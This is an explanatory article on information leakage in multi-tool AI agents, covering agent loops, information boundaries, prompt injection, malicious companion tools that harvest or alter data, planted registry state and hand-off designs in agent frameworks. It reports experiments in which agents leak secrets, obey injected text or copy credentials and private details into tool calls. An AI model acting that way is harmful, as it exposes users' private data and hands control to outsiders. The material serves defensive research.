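# Information leakage between the components of multi-tool AI agents

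## What an information boundary is in a tool-using agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. One agent may have dozens of tools and serve several people, and its designers usually want to keep some of its information separate. For example, one customer's records should not appear in another customer's answer, and the content of a stranger's web page should not determine where a payment goes. An information boundary is a rule that sets who or what may learn a piece of information, which decisions that information may influence, and for what purpose. Information leakage is the movement of information across such a boundary, whether intentional or not.

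### The agent loop

These boundaries are hard to keep in an agent because nearly everything it handles passes through one stretch of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, which ends the turn. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

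When the user writes again, the program sends the earlier messages and tool results along with the new request. The text that the model receives for one reply is its context window, a term engineers also use for the maximum length of that text. Each message has a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, that marks its source. But the program joins all the messages into a single string before the model processes them (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). An email that the agent fetched earlier and the user's latest instruction are therefore in the same string.

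Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also give the loop a compact formal description. A planner, the part of the agent that decides what happens next, takes the newest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. They write a tool *f* as a function

*f* : *D* × *str*\* → *D* × *str*

where *D* is the set of possible states of a common datastore and *str* is text. A tool call therefore has two results. The text goes back to the planner, and in the plainest design straight into the context window. The change to the datastore stays behind, where a different tool may pick it up later. Information can travel by either route.

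For larger tasks, an orchestrator often splits up the work and gives each part to a worker agent. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that this arrangement and a simpler one, in which a central agent routes requests to specialists, are the most frequent in studies of systems deployed on one platform. In Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, according to *MS-Eval* (2026), each worker has its own context window and a short list of permitted tools, and returns its results to the main agent. A hand-off transfers a task from one agent to another, along with any accompanying text. In OpenAI's agent-building kit, the receiving agent sees the entire earlier conversation unless the developer installs a filter, according to the documentation page *Handoffs*.

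Agents can also exchange information through shared state, which is a memory bank, file system or other store that several agents, steps or users read and write. An agent that receives no messages from another may still read a file the other wrote. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate design choices: who may delegate to whom, who receives each output, and who may modify a shared artifact.

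### An office assistant

Suppose a company runs one assistant for its whole staff. Ruth works in human resources, Daniel manages a project, and Leila is an engineer on Daniel's team. The assistant has four tools and a memory that persists between sessions.

| Component | What it holds | Who may read it | Who can put text into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Each colleague's correspondence | The owner | Anyone who has the address |
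| Web search | Public pages | Everyone | Anyone who can publish a page |
| Personnel database | Salaries, leave, resignations | Human resources; employees, for their own record | Human resources |
| Calendar | Appointments and the reasons for them | Times: all colleagues. Reasons: the owner | The owner, and anyone who sends an invitation |
| Shared memory | The assistant's notes from earlier sessions | Every session, whoever is asking | The assistant, after any session |

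Secrecy and trustworthiness vary independently among these tools. Costa and colleagues contrast a corporate database, which returns confidential, trusted information, with a web search, which returns public, untrusted information. The search can also have effects that outsiders observe, since a visit may appear in a website's analytics. The mailbox is a harder case because it is private but can contain text from any stranger.

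### Confidentiality, integrity and scope

A confidentiality boundary governs who may learn a fact. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that persist across queries, states that sensitive data should not flow to destinations that aren't authorised to receive it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026), a set of test scenarios for agents that several colleagues share, includes an example. Daniel wants to meet Leila, whose calendar shows a medical appointment from 10 to 11. Daniel needs to know that Leila is busy then, but not why.

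Gupta and colleagues follow contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms under which somebody first shared the information. On this view, whether a fact is private depends on who receives it and for what purpose. Their scenarios therefore record both whether the task calls for each fact and which people may see it, since a fact the task needs can still reach the wrong colleague. Human annotators who checked these judgments agreed with 86.5% of the first kind and 80.6% of the second. Even careful readers will sometimes place the boundary differently, which is a reason to write it down rather than leave it to a model's judgment each time.

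An integrity boundary governs what may influence a decision. Suppose Daniel asks an assistant to send a draft contract to a supplier. A web page may provide the supplier's opening hours, but it should not determine who receives the contract. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish informing a decision from authorising it. A retrieved document can supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory can supply evidence about the right recipient, but supplying this information does not give either source the authority to approve a wider disclosure. Similarly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing a valid reason for it.

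Prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction, is the best-known way to cross an integrity boundary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the attack as instructions placed in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The term dates from 2022. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by sending commands and data separately so that the database engine never interprets data as a command. David C argues that this fix is not available for a language model, which the article calls an "inherently confusable deputy", because the model only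 predicts the next token from all the text so far and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

An instruction inside a document is not always an attack. If Daniel asks the assistant to deal with the requests in the mailbox, a colleague's email asking for the project slides is an instruction in external data, and following it is part of the task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats such text as necessary but not sufficient for indirect prompt injection, and judges an instruction's legitimacy by who has authorised what.

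A scope boundary governs where a locally valid fact or rule applies. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks for the number of patients last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the explanation. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and receives a wrong number with no sign of the error. The agent can also misapply one user's rules for handling data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers, or working methods, such as counting each patient once when the next user wants every occurrence.

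Scope is not a form of integrity. The first user's definition came from a legitimate user and was correct for that user's question, so calling it untrusted would misdescribe the case. According to Yang and colleagues, the agent kept the definition but lost the condition under which it held. Rating how far to trust the person who supplied the definition would not restore that condition.

### Explicit, implicit and delayed flows

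Security engineers describe the path information takes across boundaries by its source, where the information enters the system, and its sink, the action or output where its arrival matters. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to agents and distinguish three classes of flow. This is groundwork for NeuroTaint, a tool that reconstructs flows from an agent's logs. They represent a run as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a tool, the arguments it received and the result it returned.

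In an explicit flow, the source's content appears in the sink, copied or reworded. For example, the assistant might read Leila's calendar and write to Daniel that Leila will be at a clinic until 11. This flow is explicit even if the calendar entry used different words or another language, because a reader could recover the content from the message.

An implicit flow changes which action the agent takes, though the source's content does not appear in it. Daniel asks for an on-call rota for the autumn. The assistant consults the personnel database for holidays, comes upon Leila's resignation, which only human resources knows about, and leaves Leila off the rota from October. The rota contains no word about a resignation, but Daniel can draw the conclusion. Cai and colleagues define this class by a comparison. Let Π be the actual run, and let Π′ be the run in which neutral text replaces the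 result of source step *i*. The flow from step *i* to sink step *j* is implicit if no fragment of that result is present in the sink's arguments and yet

toolⱼ ∉ Π′  or  argsⱼ(Π′) ≠ argsⱼ(Π).

Without the source, the agent would not have called the tool, or would have called it with different arguments. For example, if the database reply had not mentioned the resignation, Leila would still be on the rota. Searching the outgoing message for secret words would not detect this influence.

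A delayed flow, which Cai and colleagues call asynchronous provenance reuse, passes through stored state and reaches its sink in a later step or session. On Monday, Daniel tells the assistant that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the assistant saves this in shared memory. On Thursday, Ruth asks how many people left the company last year, and the assistant, using Daniel's definition, queries the personnel database for the wrong dates. The log of Ruth's session shows that the assistant read a note from memory, but not the conversation that produced the note.

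"Delayed" describes how information travels, and "explicit" and "implicit" describe what arrives, so a delayed flow can be either. Daniel's definition is a delayed, implicit flow because it changes a date range, and Ruth may never see its text. If the assistant had saved the reason for Leila's appointment and repeated it to Daniel a week later, the flow would have been delayed and explicit. None of these classes is limited to one kind of boundary. The rota breaches confidentiality without disclosing any text, and a prompt injection can work through copied content, a changed choice of tool, or a note that stays in memory for days.

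### Leaks without an attacker

Definitions of source and sink that assume an attacker are too narrow for the office assistant. None of the three flows above involved an attack, and the most damaging one came from the personnel database, which no outsider can write to. Much of the security literature, however, starts from an adversary. Cai and colleagues define a source as a tool whose output may contain attacker-controlled content, and OpenAI describes source and sink as two things an attacker needs.

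An assistant can leak information just by being helpful. If it explains why a user can't meet at ten o'clock, it is more useful than if it only declines the slot, but the explanation discloses private information. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that even when all the data is trustworthy, a model may misread what the user wants or make unnecessary tool calls, with consequences like those of an attack. Gupta and colleagues built their scenarios to isolate such failures. The users cooperate, their goals do not conflict, and every task has a correct solution that reveals nothing improper, so any leak comes from the system's own reasoning.

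Stored state makes this worse, since an agent saves notes before anyone knows who will ask for them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an assistant that serves a research group and keeps a shared playbook of methods that worked. The playbook comes to include one member's crystallography settings, which hint at unpublished work. When another member asks what the group has been doing, the assistant summarises the playbook. The assistant records whatever improves its performance and cannot separate what is safe to share from what is sensitive to one user. A filter for hostile text would not catch the leak, because the playbook contains no such text.

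### What a permission check leaves open

The usual safeguard in software is access control, which checks whether a program may use a resource before it does so. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares this to a gate because the check can only allow or deny access. A coding agent that uploads software to a server legitimately needs the server's key, so access control has to allow it. The agent should then send the key only to that server, but access control can't enforce this because its check is over before the agent uses the key.

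Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from company records, has it reviewed and sends it to a client. The job requires separate permissions to read the records, pass them to an outside processing service, show the draft to a reviewing agent and deliver the final report. Having one permission doesn't imply having the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it. Permissions also change while the information remains. A saved copy of a result can outlast access to its source, and a worker may continue after the orchestrator has changed its plan.

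Ruth asks the assistant to summarise a personnel file and then to answer a recruitment agency's email. She is allowed to read the file and to send email, so both permission checks pass. But the file is still in the context window when the model writes the reply, and neither check covers whether information from the file may go into the email.

Tighter permissions help. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a stranger's email could not set off a search of the personnel database. If Daniel's requests likewise ran with only Daniel's rights, the assistant would never have seen Leila's resignation while drawing up the rota. But the rule makes the assistant less useful, since after reading outside mail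 it can do little more than an outsider could. Tighter permissions also would not prevent the recruitment agency case if the agency's message is harmless and Ruth herself starts a fresh email to the agency with the file still in the context window. Nor would they keep Daniel's definition of "last year" out of other sessions, because it is stored in a memory that every session may read.

A different method, information-flow control, governs what happens to data after it has been accessed. It attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels again at the sink. This assumes that software can work out the right label for anything computed from labelled data. In an ordinary program the operations are known, so labels can be tracked exactly. But a language model generates new text from the whole context window, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes precise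 tracking through that step as an open problem. *SPA* describes a cautious substitute that combines the labels of everything the planner has seen into one label for the entire context, so a single untrusted email causes all the text around it to be treated as less trusted.

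## Many tools in one context window

Two tools in an agent can affect each other without exchanging data directly, because the model reads the names, descriptions and results of both in one context window. It uses all of this text to choose the next tool and write its arguments, so text from a weather tool can affect how the model uses an email tool, even though the two are not connected.

### The shared token sequence

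A developer defines a tool by four things: a name, a description of when to use it, a list of the arguments it accepts, and the function that does the work. Only the function runs outside the model. The rest is text for the model to read. Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, a paper from the NDSS security conference of 2026, write the process as two operations. If *D* is the set of descriptions of all installed tools and *Sᵢ* is the context at step *i*, the agent computes

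*Tᵢ* = select(*Sᵢ*, *D*)

*sᵢ* = exec(*Tᵢ*, *Sᵢ*)

The first operation chooses one or more tools, and the second runs them and adds their output to the context for the next step. Every tool's description is an input to the choice, even if the tool never runs. The arguments come from *Sᵢ*, which contains the earlier results.

Suppose Leila asks the office assistant to find a café near her ten o'clock appointment.

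1. The program sends the model her request, along with the descriptions of the mailbox, web search, personnel database and calendar.
2. The model requests the calendar. The program appends the entry, which gives the name and address of a clinic and the reason for the visit.
3. The model writes a query for the web search. The query needs only a neighbourhood, but the clinic's name and the reason are in the same text.

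The search company may now learn about the appointment, even though the calendar never contacted the search engine. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) studies servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It advises developers not to treat tool output as harmless by default, because the output may re-enter prompts or later tool calls.

Information crosses between tools in three main ways. A tool's description can change which other tools the model calls, a result can change the arguments of a later call, and the model can copy data into a call that doesn't need it. The first two are often implicit flows, and the third is an explicit one.

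### How descriptions change which tools run

Li, Cui and colleagues studied what happens when one tool in the pool is malicious. Its developer describes it as a companion to a popular tool, for example one that prepares the popular tool's input or checks its output. The model then has a plausible reason to call the companion just before or after the popular tool. The companion can collect information that the model passes to it, which the researchers call harvesting, or alter information passing through it, which they call polluting. In one example, a video search tool expects keywords and the number of results in a particular format. A companion that offers to produce this format receives the user's query and can return a different one. Another companion runs after a financial data tool and raises the stock price by 10% before the user sees it.

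To measure how widely this works, they built Chord, a scanner made up of three agents. For each real tool, the first agent writes two companions, one meant to run before the tool and one after it. It then gives a test agent five different tasks that call for the real tool and records whether the test agent also calls the companion. If the test agent calls it in fewer than three of the five runs, the scanner revises the companion and tries again. The second agent tests whether the companion can obtain data from the task, and the third tests whether it can change the real tool's input or output.

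The researchers collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used kits for building agents, and got 66 of them running. Companions inserted themselves next to 50 of these tools, harvested data in 48 cases and polluted data in 45 (75%, 72% and 68%, rounded down). A tool counted as affected if the attack worked in even one of five rounds, a generous threshold. However, for more than half of the affected LangChain tools, the companion designed to run first did so in all five rounds.

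The attack did not require a defect in any of these 66 tools. The percentages measure how readily the test agent, running GPT-4o, accepted another plausible tool in the pool, so the developer of the video search tool could not fix the problem by repairing that tool. The result also depends on a malicious tool being in the pool. Li, Cui and colleagues consider this realistic because developers often import tools in bundles and some repositories publish submissions without review.

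Existing defences made little difference. On ten of the affected tools, companions designed to run first succeeded in 78% of attempts without a defence and in 60% to 77% with one of four defences. None of the four reduced harvesting by these companions. Most such defences look for text that seems out of place, such as a command inside a search result, but a companion's description and output fit the task. The attack worked less well on two other models, succeeding 58% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B and 26% on Llama-4-Scout, compared with 75% on GPT-4o. Llama-4-Scout often failed to call the tools in the right order, so its lower rate may be due more to weakness at the task than to caution. All three models are now old, and the comparison is too small to predict how current ones would behave.

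### Names that persist after a task

Tool calls also depend on a registry, a table that links each tool name to a function. The model requests a tool by name, and the program looks up the name in the registry. If an entry changes, later requests for that name run different code or the same code with different settings.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. One agent registers a tool for tidying data and sets it to write dates with the year first. Another agent later calls a tool by that name, expecting the month first, and misreads the dates, but the log records only a successful call. Wang defines a persistent semantic entity as a combination of three mechanisms: a name bound to a function, an event that activates it, and a way for its effects to spread to other contexts.

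In the experiments, Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions or a persona, using prompts, substitute tools or rules triggered by keywords. A reply counted as contaminated if it reflected the planted material. All 20 models in the main panel were susceptible, at rates from 20% to 100%, with a median of 70%. The same planting method contaminated 98.9% of replies in security analysis but 27.8% in code recommendation.

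Wang then switched the three mechanisms on and off in every combination, using two models. With name binding alone, contamination was 95% on Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and 45% on Llama-3.1-8B. Without name binding, it was zero in every combination. Wang acknowledges that this zero is partly built into the design, because removing the name also removes the planted material's route into the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that contamination needed name binding in this set-up, but it does not isolate names as the sole cause. Developers also train models to follow preferences placed in their prompts, so the high rates show how strongly planted state affects replies but are little evidence of how often real systems acquire such state.

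After ten turns on Llama-3.1-8B, planted preferences and instructions still affected all ten test runs, while a planted sign-off style had dropped from nine runs to one. That model rejected false facts that contradicted what it had learned in training, such as a wrong capital for France, but two Qwen coding models kept them. The study's ICML conference abstract describes such errors as self-correcting in general, but Wang's later version withdraws that claim.

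Wang's comparison of defences offers some evidence that the shared context itself is part of the problem. When a model reviewed its answer inside the contaminated context, the effect ranged from a 45% reduction in contamination to a 14% increase. When a separate call with a clean context checked the answer, contamination fell by 20% to 79% (median 36.5%) across all eight models tested.

### How results change later calls

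Most useful agents depend on using one tool's result in the next call. To invite a colleague to a meeting, the assistant looks up the colleague's address and puts it in the invitation. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. If the directory lists two people named Leila and the assistant picks the wrong one, the meeting details can go to the wrong person even when the calendar and mailbox work correctly. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents chose the right tool but the wrong entity in 24% to 26% of single-step actions. For longer tasks, it distinguishes between starting with the wrong entity and carrying it forward, and starting with the right one but silently switching later.

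An attacker can exploit this dependence through prompt injection. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether text in one tool could make an agent reveal a secret held in another. The researchers built ten agents from six language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and gave each agent an email account, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. The tools held 64 ordinary entries and a secret string marked as confidential, and the system prompt told the agent never to disclose the string. The researchers tried 14 attack strategies across 20 arrangements of the tools, varying which tool held the secret and which held the attacker's text.

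Every agent leaked the secret under at least one attack. A plain request for it succeeded 1% to 7% of the time on most models, and the attacks raised the rates by factors of 1.3 to 8. Five defences, including special markers around untrusted text and classifiers for suspicious input, cut the success rate by factors of 1.5 to 2.7. Only replies containing the exact secret string counted as leaks, so a paraphrase or an implicit flow would not count.

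Evertz and colleagues then asked how much of the leakage came from the tools. When they put the secret in the system prompt of a model with no tools, the attacks extracted it in 14.6% of attempts from Llama 3.1 8B and 22.4% from the 70B version. When they gave each model one tool and put the secret there instead, the rates rose to 20.3% and 63.0%. They conclude that tools can amplify leakage "even in the absence of an attacker".

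The experiment does not support that last phrase. The one-tool test still used the 14 attack strategies, and when the team asked harmless questions of the models without tools, neither model leaked anything. The two tests also differ in where the secret was and in what the attack requested, since the second asked for a tool call. The comparison does show that, under attack, these models leaked a secret more often when they fetched it from a tool than when it was in their instructions. The models are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

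### Copying more than the next tool needs

The café search is an example of unnecessary copying, which can happen without an attacker and even when the agent chooses the right tool. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) describe a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital, when the city would have been enough. In their test of 20 everyday requests, 81% to 88% of tool calls by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B contained sensitive information that the tool did not need. Explicit instructions to protect privacy, with examples, reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

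Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define this kind of excess with sets. Let *D*ₜₒₜₐₗ be everything the source tool returned, *D*ₜᵣₐₙₛ the part of it that reached an outside party, *D*ᵢₙₜ the data the user meant to send, and *D*ₙₑ꜀ any other data the task required. The over-exposed data is then

*D*ₒₑ = (*D*ₜᵣₐₙₛ \ (*D*ₙₑ꜀ ∪ *D*ᵢₙₜ)) ∩ *D*ₜₒₜₐₗ

For example, a user asks an agent to take the payment date from a transaction record and email it to an auditor. The file tool returns the whole record, and the agent emails the card number and security code as well. The date belongs to *D*ᵢₙₜ and the card details to *D*ₒₑ.

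Lin and colleagues compared five agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes), giving each the same tools and the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each path from a source to a sink, they wrote five requests designed to lead the agents along it. Of 2,337 runs in which an agent followed the intended path at least once, 759 (32.48%) exposed unnecessary data. In those runs, almost 80% of the transmitted fields were unnecessary. The requests targeted paths to outside parties, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary use causes a leak. The differences between agents are more informative, because they show that the program surrounding the model matters. Claude Code over-exposed data in 11.67% of runs and Codex in 33.60%. Lin and colleagues suggest that one reason is how much retrieved text the program keeps, summarises or passes on.

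In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed fake credentials in files, databases and web pages and searched for exact copies in later tool calls. No tool was malicious and no text contained an attack. They separated tasks that required copying a credential, such as duplicating an entire project, from tasks that didn't, such as writing a report or a script. Across five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents copied credentials in 11.5% to 41.3% of the runs where they could have left them out.

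Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 74.4% of runs that moved information from a browser to local storage, but in only 2.6% of runs that turned files into documentation. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because a database query can leave out the password column, while a browser returns the page as text that the agent has to filter itself. They did not test this separately. They counted only exact matches, which would miss reworded or encoded secrets, so total exposure was probably higher.

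In the same study, detailed written rules with examples of safe output reduced GPT-5.4's unnecessary copying from 13.9% to 0.3% without noticeably reducing the number of tasks it completed. The same rules worked less well on two other models. In one set of tests, the rate of all copying, not just unnecessary copying, fell from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. A brief privacy reminder had no effect on DeepSeek.

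Software can also edit a call before it leaves the agent. Li and Xu's program compares each argument with what the tool needs and removes or generalises the rest, for example by replacing the hospital's address with "New York, NY". A permission check would either block the forecast or let the hospital's name through. In tests on 307 calls, rewriting lowered the researchers' own measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92% and kept the arguments valid. But the program can only edit what it detects. In one benchmark, its basic form found fewer than half of the direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

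### Training models to keep sources apart

Many of these effects would weaken if the model reliably distinguished its user's instructions from tool output. Developers already mark each message with a role, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that these labels do not create a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason in models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from that activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation that included the model's own reasoning. With correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an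 average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The model was evidently identifying the source of text by its style more than by its label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

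An instruction hierarchy tries to make the labels count through training. In OpenAI's version, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, which outrank tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let *Bᵢ₋₁* be the set of replies still allowed by the higher-ranking messages, and *Cᵢ* the replies that satisfy the next message down. Then

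*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁* ∩ *Cᵢ* if the two sets overlap, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁* if they do not.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with such conflicts. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them against the latest version of the model in training. A short program then checked whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranking instruction.

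| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections: score for resisting them | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark: score for resisting attacks | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Human attackers who could revise their attempts: share of tasks in which they succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. People who could adapt their attacks still succeeded in more than one task in ten, though they needed more attempts. Adding a second model to monitor the replies reduced this to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished system, and its success rate started low but rose during training. Other defences have performed worse. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

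The hierarchy also depends on the program assigning the right rank to each piece of text. In the original scheme, as Guo and colleagues describe it, tool definitions belong to the system message, so a third party's tool description could receive the highest rank. A companion tool's offer of help also need not conflict with any instruction. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the agent's own software passes lower-ranking content back to the model at a higher rank.

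Other researchers have tried to build the distinction into the model's input. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Normally the word "send" has the same embedding in a user's request and in a web page. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adds a learned signal for the token's rank in the hierarchy. *ASIDE* (2025) instead applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation gives the same word a different embedding in each role while preserving the distances between data tokens.

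An attacker who controls only the words of a web page cannot change the rotation, so the label is harder to imitate. Later layers of the model may still fail to use the label correctly, and the method fails if the program assigns the wrong role. Some agent designs avoid relying on the model's judgment by keeping tool results out of the planner's context.

Much unnecessary copying would also continue even if models separated instructions from data better. The tools in *MCPHunt* were harmless and the users' requests were legitimate, so the model had no lower-ranking command to reject. Leila's calendar entry contains no instruction either, so a model that ranked every instruction correctly could still put the clinic's name into the search for a café.

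## What routing and hand-off designs let each agent see

If each tool had its own agent, with its own context window, Leila's calendar entry would not share a context with the web search query. Developers who split work between agents often do so for a different reason, which is to limit context rot, the tendency of models to become less reliable as their context grows. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) list three common remedies in *SmoothAgent*: cutting or summarising the history, moving tool output into files, and starting a sub-agent with a clean context. These remedies are meant to reduce the amount of text, so a short, relevant sentence can remain after all three even if the next agent should not see it.

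### Six designs

The simplest design is a single agent, whose context keeps every tool result until the program shortens it. The other designs divide the work among several agents. In a star, workers communicate only through an orchestrator. A hand-off transfers the conversation itself to another agent. In a chain, agents work in a fixed order and each receives the previous one's output. In a mesh, agents message each other without a central coordinator. Agents can also share state through a state object or a blackboard.

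| Design | What the next component receives by default | What it returns | Who decides what to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | All earlier messages and tool results | Text added to the same context | Nobody, until the program shortens the history |
| Orchestrator and workers (star) | A task message from the orchestrator | A report to the orchestrator | The orchestrator on the way out, the worker on the way back |
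| Full-history hand-off | The conversation so far | A reply to the user or, in some frameworks, its whole working history | The developer, through an optional filter |
| Chain | The previous agent's output | Its own output, to the next agent | Each agent, for the one after it |
| Mesh | Messages from its peers, and often the full goal | Messages to its peers | Each sender |
| State object or blackboard | Whatever the store contains | Changes to the store | The developer, if the store has read permissions |

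In a star, chain or mesh, a language model selects what to leave out each time it writes a message, whereas in a full-history hand-off or a common store, software passes on everything unless a developer has restricted it.

In a star, the workers are separate from one another, but the orchestrator reads all their reports and writes all their tasks, so a fact can pass from one worker to another through it. Many systems combine several designs. For example, if the workers in a star can all write to a shared folder, they can also exchange information without going through the orchestrator.

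### Defaults in current frameworks

Developers usually build on a framework with its own defaults, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Code, or Inspect, the agent-testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Multi Agent* describes Inspect's designs.

| Mechanism | What the new agent starts with | What comes back | Optional controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK: hand-off | The entire earlier conversation | Nothing separate: the new agent takes over the conversation | A filter on the history it receives |
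| Inspect: hand-off | The full history, without system messages | Its own working history, without system messages | Filters in both directions |
| Inspect: agent used as a tool | A single piece of text | Its last message | None described |
| Claude Code: fresh subagent | A task message, plus standing project instructions and a snapshot of the code repository's status | A final report | A list of permitted tools; a setting that leaves out most project instructions |
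| Claude Code: fork | The whole conversation, with the same system prompt and tools | A final result | A rule that prevents forks |

In OpenAI's kit, a filter is a function that takes the existing input and returns a replacement. The kit includes a ready-made filter that removes tool calls. Inspect has a similar one, and another that keeps only the agent's last message when the agent returns its output. Inspect also removes system messages by default, because one agent's instructions can confuse another, for example by referring to tools the other doesn't have.

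OpenAI's kit can also present an agent as a tool. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer.

A fresh context limits what a subagent starts with, but not what it can look up. In Claude Code, a subagent gets every tool available to subagents unless the developer lists the permitted ones. In a multi-agent mode of OpenAI's API, subagents share the tools of the original request. A subagent that starts without the personnel file may therefore still be able to open it.

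A Claude Code subagent that resumes after finishing a task keeps all its earlier messages and tool results. Developers can also give it a memory directory that persists across conversations, so information can pass from one session to another.

Defaults also change between versions. According to OpenAI's release notes, version 0.6.0 of the Agents SDK began packing the earlier conversation into a single message, and version 0.7.0 made this opt-in. Claude Code made a larger change: according to Anthropic, since version 2.1.302 Claude can start a fork in a developer's application without any configuration. After an update, an application whose workers used to start with only a task message may give one of them the entire conversation. Developers who rely on fresh contexts have to add a rule that blocks forks.

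Claude Code scans each subagent's final report before the main agent reads it. The scan inserts a backslash into text that imitates the program's own messages, and sometimes adds a warning line. It does not check whether the content is malicious, and it does not remove or reword anything, so a report that mentions a salary would reach the main agent unchanged.

Inspect also lets developers run agents in a fixed order and pass a state object from one to the next. The framework copies the object for each agent, so agents working in parallel cannot overwrite each other's changes. Every agent that receives a full copy can still read all of it, but developers can pass a narrower query instead.

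### The office assistant under two designs

Suppose the company divides its assistant into a main agent and a mail agent. Ruth asks for a summary of Leila's personnel file. The main agent reads the file and writes a summary that includes Leila's salary and her resignation. Ruth then asks the assistant to find out what a recruitment agency charges to place an engineer.

With a full-history hand-off, the mail agent receives both of Ruth's requests, the file and the summary, although it needs only the second request. Because all of this is in its context, its email to the agency may mention that Leila is leaving in October or give her salary as a guide. A filter that removes tool calls would remove the database exchange but leave the summary, because the main agent wrote it as an ordinary message.

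When the mail agent finishes, Inspect by default also adds that agent's working history to the main conversation, including any emails it opened. If a stranger had put an instruction in one of those emails, an agent with access to the personnel database would then read it.

With a fresh worker, the mail agent receives one message asking it to find out the agency's fee for placing an engineer. It can't quote the file because it has never seen it. But the main agent, which wrote the message, has seen the file and might helpfully add that the new engineer should start in October. Even without Leila's name, that date would reveal something from the file to the agency. In the other direction, the main agent doesn't see the emails, but the mail agent's report may repeat a sentence from one of them.

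Using a fresh worker reduces a long history to one short message, which is easier for a person or program to check. The message may still contain private information.

### Choosing what a worker receives

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe a system in which an orchestrator creates a new worker for each part of a task. They define a worker by four components:

Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*)

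*I* is the instruction, *C* the context that comes with it, *T* the set of tools and *M* the language model. The worker can use only the tools in *T* and sees only *I* and *C* at the start. It typically returns a short summary of the result, any relevant files or references, and any error messages.

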